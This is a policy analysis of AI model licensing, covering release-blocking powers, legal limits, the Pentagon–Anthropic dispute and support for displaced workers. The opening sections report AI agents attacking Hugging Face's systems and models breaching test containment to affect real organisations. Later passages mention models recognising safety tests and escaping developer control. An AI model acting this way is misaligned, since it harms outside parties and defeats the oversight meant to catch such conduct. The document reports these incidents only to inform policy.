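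A law that covered only releases would have done little to prevent this attack, since a research model that OpenAI used only internally carried out most of it. The other model involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the government had cleared for launch by 8 July, the day the main attack began. According to OpenAI's technical report, the safeguards on its public products would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe, so the public version of Sol was better protected than the copies running inside the company.

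Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained access to outsiders' systems during tests. An evaluation partner built the tests, and a configuration error connected them to the internet even though the models had been told they were in a simulation. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed an incident from January. After finding it in August, the company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

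Government tests can go wrong too. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, as was its normal practice at the time. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer allows internet access by default. A law requiring more tests should therefore set rules for containing them, or the tests will add to the risk they are meant to measure.

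The power to block releases could be extended to models that companies use internally, as the draft SAFE AI Act would do. This would already matter, since Anthropic revealed in August that its staff were heavily using an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE. Anthropic considers its internal use of its models more likely than customers' use to lead to a catastrophe through misalignment.

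A company's internal use of a model has no launch date on which a regulator can decide whether to allow it. Researchers run many versions of a model while training it, and approving each one would be very slow. METR (2026) suggested in a June progress report that regularly assessing a whole company looks more promising than assessing each model when it becomes public. Officials could then order a company to pause its tests or improve its monitoring without judging every version.

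The right moment to act depends on the danger. A terrorist who wants help making a pathogen needs access to the model, so a decision before release comes at about the right time. But a model that might escape its developer's control can do so as soon as the developer gives it tools and a task, which may happen before release.

### Open and foreign models escape the order

An American order cannot recall weights that are already public or stop a Chinese company such as Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 rivalled the best American models in July. If a foreign open model can do everything the blocked model could, the order protects nobody and gives the foreign company more customers. The foreign model may also have weaker safeguards.

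Blocking a release can still give defenders time. American companies have often reached new abilities first, as Anthropic did with Mythos in hacking. Delaying general access to such an ability by some months gives software makers a chance to fix the flaws it would expose. The same delay helps less against biological threats, because developing vaccines and better ways to detect outbreaks takes years. In either case, blocking a model only postpones the problem unless someone uses the time to address the underlying weakness.

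Officials may also have some control over how people run open models. Perez proposes an emergency power to order cloud companies to cut off a dangerous system. The largest models need data-centre hardware to run well, so such an order could affect many US users of a foreign model. It would not affect foreign data centres, or a smaller model on someone's own computer. Only agreements with other governments could deal with those cases, and a country with no power over its own developers would find such agreements hard to negotiate.

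### Delay withholds benefits

A blocked model cannot help people either. The June 2026 export-control order forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 from its only users, a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, while attackers kept whatever tools they already had. In July, Hugging Face's security team used its own agents to detect and stop OpenAI's agents. A long delay could also postpone medical research or other work that saves lives, and these losses are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people who would have benefited.

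Lyons thinks the Mythos case shows that no mandate is necessary, because Anthropic restricted the model voluntarily. He expects "companies with superior knowledge of their own models" to keep policing themselves to protect their reputations and sales, and lawsuits to punish those that don't.

Anthropic acted well in April, but its restraint is little evidence of how another company would act, or how Anthropic would act under more pressure. Lyons also wrote in May, before it emerged that OpenAI had not known for about a week what its own agents had done to Hugging Face. That incident weakens the argument that AI companies should regulate themselves because they know their own systems best.

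Narrower orders are the better way to limit the harm from delay. A government can keep a model from the general public while letting hospitals, software companies and security teams use it under supervision. It can also let the model return once the developer has fixed a specific fault. According to Perez, Fable 5 came back after Anthropic trained a new filter to block the reported bypass. Partial access also has risks, since each additional user might leak or misuse the model, but it loses far fewer of the benefits than a complete ban.

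### An invented example

These objections affect different parts of one calculation, as a numerical example shows. Its numbers are invented, and nobody has measured these quantities for real models.

Suppose 2 percent of new frontier models would be dangerous to release, and a test catches 80 percent of them but wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous, and the test flags 16 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 safe models. A flagged model therefore has a 16 in 114 chance of being dangerous, or about 14 percent.

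That sounds like a poor reason to block anything, since about six out of seven flagged models are safe. But whether to block also depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *H* the expected harm from releasing a dangerous model, *s* the share of that harm that blocking would avert, and *C* the cost of the delay. Blocking is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* × *s* > *C*.

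With *p* at 14 percent, blocking breaks even when the harm averted by stopping a model that really is dangerous is about seven times the cost of delay. Suppose delaying a model costs $2 billion in lost benefits. The table shows the average harm averted for each flagged model the government blocks.

| Harm from releasing a dangerous model | If blocking averts half the harm | If blocking averts a tenth |
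|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.7 billion | $0.14 billion |
| $100 billion | $7 billion | $1.4 billion |
| $1 trillion | $70 billion | $14 billion |

Blocking is worth its $2 billion cost in three of the six cases. If the potential harm is $100 billion, whether blocking is worthwhile depends on the share of that harm it would avert. That share would be low if an equivalent open model were about to appear or if the main danger came from internal use. Letting defenders keep access to the model would reduce the cost of delay and so make blocking worthwhile in more cases.

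The example also shows why an unreliable test can be useful. Suppose the harm is $100 billion and blocking averts half of it. Without a test, blocking every model would cost $2 billion per model and avert an average of only $1 billion in harm. Blocking only the flagged models would avert an average of $7 billion each. If models learned to recognise the test and it caught only 40 percent of the dangerous ones, a flagged model would be dangerous about 7.5 percent of the time. Blocking it would still avert more harm than it cost, on average, but 12 of the 20 dangerous models would get through.

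If a catastrophe would cause $1 trillion in harm, the government should by this calculation block every model, whatever its test result. Even a model that passes has about a 0.45 percent chance of being dangerous, and blocking it would avert an average of $2.3 billion in harm if blocking averts half the harm. People who expect a catastrophe at least that large therefore have reason to prefer a general pause or ban to licensing, and only a very accurate test would give them reason to change their minds.

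If the law required judges to find that a model was more likely than not to be dangerous, they would reject every order based on this test alone, including those that would avert $70 billion of harm at a cost of $2 billion. A lower standard of proof makes sense for a short initial block, during which officials could test the model again. If the second test were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first, a model that failed both would be dangerous about 57 percent of the time. But a model that can recognise one test may well recognise the other, so the second should use a different method.

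Even with a good second test, most of the models that the government blocked at first would be safe, and their developers would need a quick decision. An official who wanted to punish a company for political reasons would also have many flagged models to choose from.

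## Political abuse, industry capture and constitutional limits

Licensing can allow officials to demand things unrelated to safety before they let a company release its main product. It can also allow companies that help write the rules to make them hard for rivals to meet. Critics of licensing fear both, and both have happened in other licensed industries.

### How officials have misused licences

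In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) predicts that an AI regulator would punish companies the government dislikes. Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, accuses the Food and Drug Administration of putting drugs through extra reviews for political reasons.

The morning-after pill is a well-documented case of politics at the FDA. In 2011 the agency concluded that girls of any age could safely buy Plan B One-Step without a prescription. The health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the agency a year before a presidential election. In 2013 a federal judge ordered the FDA to allow sales without a prescription at any age, calling her decision politically motivated and scientifically unjustified.

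Officials can also charge for permission. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, in return for export licences. The export statute bars fees on licence applications. The Commerce Department, which issues those licences, used the same body of law against Anthropic's models ten months later.

Broadcasting is the closest parallel to AI, because the licensed business produces speech. In September 2025 Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses television stations, objected to a monologue by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel and said "we can do this the easy way or the hard way". Carr issued no order, but within hours Nexstar, which owned many local stations and needed the commission's approval for a merger, dropped the show, and ABC suspended it. ABC brought Kimmel back within a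 week.

Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, expects conditions on AI approvals to drift from safety toward politics. Officials might start by asking for guardrails against cyber weapons, and a later administration might ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. He notes that China's registration of AI services began as a light requirement after launch and became a licence. This is good evidence that registration can become licensing, but weaker evidence that safety rules turn political, since China's 2023 measures required loyalty to socialist values from the start.

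The United States already sets political conditions on the models it buys. In July 2025 Trump told federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's principles of "ideological neutrality". A company that disliked those principles could still sell to everyone else. If an official made those principles a condition of a licence, the company would have to meet them to sell to anyone.

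### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he threatened to either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. These threats contradict each other, because the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

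Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. Read literally, Hegseth's ban meant that a firm that sold boots to the army could not use Claude for its payroll. The formal designation followed within days.

Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the courts disagreed. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the Pentagon, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)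 gives the fullest account of that opinion.

| | Judge Lin, San Francisco, 27 August | D.C. Circuit panel, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement statute, section 3252 | A broader supply-chain security act of 2018 |
| Was Anthropic a "supply chain risk"? | No | Yes, and its motives did not matter |
| Did officials punish it for its speech? | Yes | No, they acted because it refused a contract term |
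| Was it owed a hearing first? | Yes | No, a later chance to respond was enough |
| Result | Struck down this designation and blocked the wider bans | Left the other designation in force |

Judge Lin relied heavily on what officials said and did. Trump had called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth had accused it of arrogance. The Pentagon's only justification was a four-page memo that an official wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. The day after the designation became final, the same official emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

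The appeals panel gave more weight to the military's position. Anthropic could not switch off a model already running on Pentagon systems, but it shaped each new version through training, and the panel said the Pentagon could not use systems "trapped in amber". According to Reuters, the panel took seriously the possibility that an overly constrained model could shut down during an operation.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on similar grounds. He agrees that national security should not end judicial review, but thinks Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another vendor, which Lin said it could do, but it does not explain the ban on contractors' unrelated business.

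According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Associated Press' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was also expected to fight Judge Lin's ruling.

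The dispute supports the fear of abuse even if the Pentagon eventually wins. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, wrote that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The Pentagon was only one of Anthropic's customers, whereas an official who controlled releases could threaten a developer's whole business.

### Rules that keep rivals out

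The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. The US airline industry became the standard example. Between 1950 and 1974, the Civil Aeronautics Board received 79 applications from companies to start scheduled interstate airlines and granted none. Pacific Southwest Airlines, which was not regulated by the board because it flew only within California, charged about half as much as the regulated airlines did on routes of similar length.

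The Civil Aeronautics Board could turn an airline away because it thought the public did not need another one, and existing airlines could make that argument at hearings. The FAA could consider only safety when it certified the same companies' aircraft. An AI law that considers only danger would give established developers fewer grounds for opposing new competitors. They could still press for safety tests that suited their own products, such as a requirement for a monitoring system that only they had built.

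Capture can also make a regulator too lenient. Any AI agency that relies on developers' staff, as the FAA relies on Boeing's, runs this risk.

So far, the evidence mostly shows that AI companies have opportunities to capture regulation, not that they have done so. Anthropic has drafted a bill, and the industry may get to fund and staff its own regulator. But in June the government acted against Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies with the most influence over the debate. Companies may also benefit from reporting their rivals. Anthropic traced the complaint about Fable 5 to researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic but also sells its own models. Nothing suggests that Amazon acted in bad faith, but a regulator should still check such reports before acting on them.

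### How well the safeguards would work

Supporters of licensing have proposed several protections, and they vary a good deal in value.

Size thresholds protect start-ups from capture, but they do nothing to prevent political abuse and may make it easier. When a law covers five companies, an official can write a rule in general terms that in practice burdens only one of them.

Equal treatment would help a developer whose competitor sells a model with the same abilities, as Anthropic said was the case with Fable 5. A company whose model is ahead of all others has no comparable competitor, and classified tests would hide most comparisons even where competitors exist.

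Fixed grounds for action help most, provided that Congress words them tightly. The 2018 act covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and lists this alongside sabotage. Judge Henderson read "manipulate" as requiring deception, but the majority applied it to Anthropic, a supplier that had openly stated its terms, and said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". An AI statute that let officials block a model for "unacceptable risk" would give them far more discretion.

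Judge Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures within a month, but in April the D.C. Circuit refused to do so, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in an active military conflict. Judges will often make the same choice when officials cite national security, so a developer cannot count on quick relief from the courts. Some companies will not sue at all, because they need the regulator's approval for their next model.

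In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londoño (2026) warns that the government's power to punish AI companies still has few clear limits. Londoño dislikes formal licensing but thinks the government's informal control is worse in some respects, because a statute would at least require published reasons and allow appeals. Officials can use export controls and procurement bans whether or not Congress passes a licensing law, so refusing to pass one does not remove the danger of abuse.

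### Are weights or outputs speech?

The Constitution sets limits that no agency can waive. The First Amendment forbids laws abridging freedom of speech, so the first question is whether an AI model is speech, which the Supreme Court has not decided.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), the fullest treatment of constitutional limits on AI licensing, finds that requiring approval for AI models would probably survive in court. The paper is not neutral, because Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence.

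On one view, the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, because engineers write them in readable code and discuss them with one another. This reasoning doesn't extend to the weights, because they are trillions of numbers that serve as instructions to a machine, and nobody expresses an idea by listing them.

Their main precedent is the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program when the government treated such programs as munitions requiring an export licence. In 1999 an appeals panel ruled for him. Its ruling protected the source code, which programmers read, but did not extend that protection to the compiled version that a computer runs. The decision does not bind other courts, because the full court set it aside for a rehearing that never took place.

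The First Amendment protects films even though nobody can read a compressed video file, which weakens the argument that model weights are not speech because people cannot read them. A developer could argue that weights, like the video file, are a format for conveying expression. Courts might respond that a film has fixed content and a model does not, but they would be deciding a new legal question.

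Model outputs have a better claim to First Amendment protection. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that a person produces with a model, as they protect speech made with other tools, but they do not expect the model to have rights of its own. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar they cite, focuses instead on the rights of listeners. American law protects the speech of foreign propagandists and even of the dead, because living Americans have a right to hear it. On that reasoning, a model's output could be protected without any human author. A licence would then restrict what millions of people may read, and a court would examine it much more sceptically than Mark and Scher expect.

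### Prior restraint and *Freedman v. Maryland*

A prior restraint stops speech before it happens, and courts presume it is unlawful. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met its heavy burden of justification. In 1979 a judge did stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. The same problem would arise with open model weights.

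Courts treat licensing schemes somewhat more leniently. The leading case concerns a Maryland law that required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman, a Baltimore theatre operator, showed a film without submitting it, and the state convicted him even though it admitted that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction in 1965. It held that the censor must bear the burden of proving that a film is unprotected, must license it or go to court within a short fixed time, and must allow a prompt decision by a judge.

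Mark and Scher treat a licence to release a model as this kind of restraint. Drawing also on later cases, they say a valid scheme needs clear standards, quick decisions and court review, with the burden on the government to justify a refusal. They believe an approval process can meet all these requirements.

The last requirement is harder to meet than they suggest. The drug and aircraft laws they take as models require the company to prove that its product is safe, but *Freedman* requires the government to prove that it may stop the speech, and a law cannot fully do both. If courts treated releasing a model as protected speech, a regulator that blocked a release only because the tests were inconclusive would struggle to defend its decision.

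A licensing law could avoid the safeguards required by *Freedman* if courts saw it as content-neutral. A city may require a permit for any large gathering in a park without those safeguards, as long as officials do not grant or deny permits based on the message. Mark and Scher argue that testing whether a model can hack or resist control concerns conduct. A test for bioweapon instructions depends on what the text says, so a court might apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher think such a rule could survive that scrutiny, because in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching peaceful negotiation to designated terrorist groups without requiring proof of an imminent attack.

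Mandatory safety tests might also change what models say about other subjects. Mark and Scher mention an experiment in which researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave malicious answers in unrelated conversations. A developer that retrained a model to pass a biology test might unintentionally change how the model answers political questions. Proof of this side effect would strengthen a legal challenge, though a court would probably care more about whether officials had intended it.

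### When pressure becomes coercion

Officials may criticise a company or ask it for help, but they may not threaten it to suppress speech. The Supreme Court unanimously restated this rule in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's insurance regulator, had told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook its violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held that this would be unlawful if true. Judges consider the official's tone and powers, whether the official mentioned consequences, and whether the listener took the words as a threat.

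The request that OpenAI delay GPT-5.6 fits much of that description. Officials had just used their power against a competitor, and OpenAI did as they asked. But *Vullo* protects speech, so a request to hold a model back while security teams prepared would break the rule only if the launch counted as speech or if officials were punishing OpenAI for something it had said. If officials had used the same pressure to change the model's answers about the president, OpenAI would have had a very strong case.

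*Vullo* also helped Anthropic in its case against the Pentagon. The government argued that a contract dispute involved no speech, but Judge Lin cited *Vullo* to show that officials cannot avoid the First Amendment by attacking a critic's business relationships. Her finding still depended on unusually good evidence of motive. *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026) criticises the officials' hostile posts, but those posts are much of the reason Anthropic won, and retaliation would be harder to prove against a regulator who kept quiet.

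### How clearly Congress must grant the power

Agencies have only the powers Congress gives them. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to claim a power of great economic and political significance. Mark and Scher conclude that general AI licensing needs a new statute. Justice Brett Kavanaugh has noted that the Court has not applied this rule to national security or foreign policy, which may explain why officials rely on laws in those fields.

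Congress must also give an agency some principle to follow. This requirement is easy to meet because courts have accepted phrases as loose as "the public interest". Mark and Scher worry more that an agency with a valid statute would write its rules too slowly to keep up with AI.

### Notice and a hearing

The Fifth Amendment entitles a company to fair procedure before the government takes away its liberty or property. Courts weigh the company's interest, the chance that a hearing would prevent a mistake, and the government's reasons for acting quickly. In August the D.C. Circuit ruled for Hesai, a laser-sensor maker that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. The court held that the government had to notify the company, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing, unless there was a specific need for urgency.

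A company's reply can be valuable even if it takes days. The Pentagon's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic could not do this, and the government's lawyers later stopped claiming that it could. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company could readily have cleared up the misunderstanding if anyone had asked. The D.C. Circuit panel held that any error in skipping notice was harmless, because Anthropic had since responded and failed to change Hegseth's mind. That reasoning is unsatisfying, since officials are less likely to change their minds after announcing a decision.

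How much a developer can demand also depends on whether it already has a licence. A licence holder has a legal interest that the government cannot simply take away, while a first-time applicant has a much weaker claim. Mark and Scher advise Congress to specify exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

### The June directive and a licensing statute

The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 relied on export controls, which Congress has plainly authorised, but it is less clear that the law applied to these models. Foreign users typed questions into Anthropic's service and never received the weights. For years, the Commerce Department had told cloud companies that letting foreigners use software remotely, without sending them a copy, was generally not an export.

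The procedure was even weaker, because the letter Anthropic received named no specific concern, and there was no published standard, no deadline for a decision and very little access to the courts. If a model is speech, this procedure fails every part of the *Freedman* test, and the panel in Bernstein's case rejected export licensing of his source code for much the same defects. An emergency could justify acting before a hearing, but not withholding the reasons afterwards. A claim of retaliation would need evidence of motive, which the letter did not provide. Since the government soon lifted the restrictions, a court may never rule on these questions.

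A licensing statute would settle the question of authority and could require notice, written reasons and a quick appeal. It would be most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because it would apply to every covered release, including models for Americans. Some bills in Congress are more vulnerable than others. The revised FRONTIER Act contains no federal safety standards, which is probably acceptable as a delegation of power but risky in a law that licenses speech. The MONITOR Act would let a regulator block a model by never answering, which *Freedman* forbids.

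Congress could reduce the risk by allowing the agency to hold a release briefly, after which it would have to prove its case to a judge or allow the release. Anthropic's October draft comes close to this, since it provides for 45-day court orders and puts the burden of proof on the Commerce Department. Safety advocates found this design too weak, but it is also the most likely to survive if the Supreme Court decides that models are speech.

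## Proposals to support workers displaced by AI

A law against releasing dangerous models would not help workers who lose their jobs to safe ones. When Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that the government have the power to block AI deployments, it also published an Economic Policy Framework, under which the government would give workers more help as unemployment rose. Economists and members of Congress have made narrower proposals. Governments have tried most of the main measures before, with mixed results.

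### Displacement by late 2026

AI had not caused mass unemployment by the end of 2026. The US unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026). But hiring was weak, and employers shed 6,000 jobs that month after adding an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year. In October the layoff rate was 1 percent, near its historic low, and job openings rose in finance and professional services, which look especially vulnerable to AI (Irwin, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, 2026).

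Some companies say they are cutting jobs because of AI. Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 such layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts announced job cuts each month. Employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026) reports the November figure and puts the total for the year so far at 142,393, about a fifth of all announced cuts.

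The count of job cuts attributed to AI depends on when large companies announce their plans and which reason they choose to give, so its drop over the summer and recovery in November do not mean that AI's ability to replace people changed in the same way. An announcement can also come years before some of the job losses. In November, for instance, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030 (Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*).

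Counts based on employers' explanations can overstate or understate the jobs lost to AI. A company with weak sales may prefer to tell investors that it is automating. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) notes that Challenger's figures record what employers say and do not independently measure the cause. The figures also miss companies that stop hiring or let a team shrink as people leave. Other companies cut staff to pay for AI, whether or not it can do the work. Goldman's model, which doesn't rely on announcements, estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June.

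The best evidence of harm concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of Americans up to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Much of that gap could come from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. The economists found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no widespread displacement across the economy.

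Critics have blamed the gap on interest rates, overhiring by technology companies and the after-effects of the pandemic, according to Fortune (2026). Those explanations have become harder to defend as the gap has widened, but they may still explain part of it. However, companies that use AI intensively increased their early-career staff by 10 to 12 percent compared with similar companies that adopted it more slowly, according to a study summarised in Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*. Two Harvard researchers replied that growing companies may simply spend more on everything, including AI.

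Goldman expects AI to displace about one in eleven workers, and it found that companies have tended to delay automation layoffs until downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Displacement may therefore come later and all at once, in which case a programme that takes two years to set up would miss the people who need it most.

### Anthropic's three levels

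Anthropic (2026) ties its recommendations mainly to the national unemployment rate. At first, each level of measures adds to the earlier ones, but the company expects to phase out some early measures if demand for human work falls permanently.

| Unemployment | What the government would add for workers |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Wage insurance; tax credits for companies that retain and redeploy staff; training grants; better job matching; easier entry to licensed occupations |
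| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance; extra help for workers in hard-hit industries; monthly payments for basic needs |
| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, with broader eligibility and larger, longer wage insurance; more publicly funded work in fields such as teaching and care |

At the first level, most people who lose a job can find another, but it may pay less. Wage insurance would make up part of the difference for a limited time. A retention credit would cut a company's taxes for several years if it moved workers into substantially different roles when it adopted AI. Training grants would pay for courses tied to jobs that employers are trying to fill. Anthropic also proposes investment accounts at this level, though it acknowledges they would not cushion job losses in the near term.

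At 10 percent unemployment, finding any job becomes the main problem. Unemployment benefits would last longer automatically and on the same terms in every state, so workers wouldn't have to wait for Congress to pass an emergency extension. Monthly payments for food, housing and healthcare could go to people who had used up their benefits and to new entrants to the labour market who had searched for some time without finding work. Anyone who took a job in a field with a labour shortage, such as child care or infrastructure, could receive more.

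The last level is for an economy that produces record output while employing far fewer people. Benefits based on a person's old salary would gradually converge on a common minimum, because paying a former lawyer more than a former cashier is harder to justify after several years. Anthropic is much less sure of its recommendations here and says new taxes may be needed to pay for them.

The framework doesn't specify which historical peak it means. Unemployment reached 14.8 percent in April 2020 and an estimated 25 percent in 1933. If lasting support began only above the 1933 level, tens of millions of people could be out of work while the government still treated the problem as a bad recession.

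The order of the levels also fits the current evidence poorly. The clearest harm so far is to young people who have not been hired. They generally cannot claim unemployment insurance without a recent work record, and wage insurance requires a previous wage. Training may help them, but the basic needs payments would not start until unemployment had more than doubled.

### Narrower proposals

Several economists favour adapting Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the American programme for people who lost jobs because of imports. It offered retraining, income support during training, and wage insurance for some older workers. Congress let it stop accepting new groups of workers in 2022. Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning have outlined a version for automation that would initially cost about $700 million a year, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025). Ioana Marinescu of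 the University of Pennsylvania favours a similar "AI insurance".

The proposed budget is small. Divided among the 142,393 job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, it comes to about $4,900 a worker. If one in eleven workers, Goldman's figure, lost their jobs evenly over ten years, it would come to about $450 a worker. Mittal and Manning would let the programme grow as more workers are displaced, perhaps funded by a tax on the AI revenue of very large companies.

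Abigail Ball and Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative think tank, propose paying employers about $10,000 a year for each formal trainee, with money taken from existing subsidies for higher education. Their plan requires no proof that anyone lost a job to AI, and it could help young people who have never had a job. But it would do little for a 55-year-old who needs an income now, and some employers would collect the grant for people they would have trained anyway.

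In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department about layoffs caused by AI. The bill would not pay workers anything, but better data would help the government decide when to act. One limitation is that companies would judge the cause of their own layoffs.

The trade programme would help only workers who could link their job loss to AI. The training grant would reach people through employers. Anthropic's plan would mostly base help on what had happened to people, whatever the cause.

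### Wage insurance

The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive studied the wage insurance in the trade programme. Only workers aged 50 or over could get it, so the economists compared people who had lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50. In the two years after the job loss, eligibility raised the chance of being employed by 8 to 17 percentage points. Over four years, eligible workers earned about $18,000 more, mainly because they returned to work sooner. The economists calculated that the insurance paid for itself through lower spending on other benefits and higher tax revenue.

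These results are very good, but the comparison group makes them harder to apply elsewhere. That group, workers just under 50, could still get the trade programme's retraining and extended income support, which may have kept some of them out of work longer. Wage insurance might achieve less when the alternative is ordinary unemployment insurance.

A Canadian experiment in the 1990s was less encouraging. Researchers randomly offered some laid-off workers in five cities 75 percent of their lost earnings for up to two years, capped at 250 Canadian dollars a week, if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. The offer raised full-time employment by only about four percentage points in the first six months and hardly reduced unemployment claims. In 2003, Germany introduced a scheme that paid workers aged 50 and over half the difference in take-home pay between their old and new jobs. Few people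 used it, and evaluators found no clear effect on employment.

Both foreign schemes were generous on paper, so a larger payment would not necessarily have fixed them. For wage insurance to get workers back to work sooner, they have to know about it while looking for a job and be willing to accept a lower wage. Even if it gets nobody back to work sooner, it can still be worthwhile because it replaces lost income, but taxpayers would then bear its full cost.

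The American rules would also need to change for many of the people AI is likely to displace. The trade programme paid workers half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, but only if the new job paid no more than $50,000 a year, and it limited total payments to $10,000. A 52-year-old marketing manager who lost a job paying $80,000 and took one paying $50,000 would receive $1,250 a month, so the payments would end after eight months. They would replace one-sixth of the $60,000 in wages the manager lost over two years.

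The limit mattered much less to the factory workers the programme mostly served. Someone whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 would have received half the loss, or $5,000, in each of the two years.

The ceiling on the new wage also created a bad incentive. In a new job paying $50,000 a year, the manager would receive $110,000 over two years, including the insurance, but at $51,000 the manager would not qualify and would receive only $102,000. A better scheme would reduce payments gradually as the new wage rose. Anthropic proposes wage insurance with a time limit and a cap but gives no figures for either, and those would determine whether the insurance helped professionals much.

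### Training and retention

General training programmes have a modest record. In the late 1980s, researchers randomly assigned about 20,000 disadvantaged applicants to a federal training programme or to a control group. Adults who were offered places earned roughly $1,000 more over the following 30 months, but young people's earnings did not rise. A later trial in 28 areas tested the next version of the programme. Career counselling and help with job searches raised earnings, but adding access to government-funded training brought no further gain in the first 30 months.

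Those follow-ups may have been too short. A 2018 review of more than 200 studies from around the world found that training had little effect at first and more after two or three years. Hyman also studied training under the trade programme, whose officials varied in how readily they approved applications. Workers whose applications happened to go to a more lenient official gained about $50,000 over ten years, although the annual benefit eventually faded. An earlier official evaluation had found that, four years later, participants earned less than similar workers outside the programme. Hyman's method is more convincing because people who seek retraining may have worse prospects in ways that a matched comparison misses.

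Programmes linked to particular employers and industries have done better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of several such programmes and found that they raised earnings after training by between just over a tenth and more than a third. One of the trials, WorkAdvance, included about 2,600 applicants to four training providers. The successful providers taught skills that employers recognised and helped people into better-paid industries, so participants earned higher wages and were also more likely to find work.

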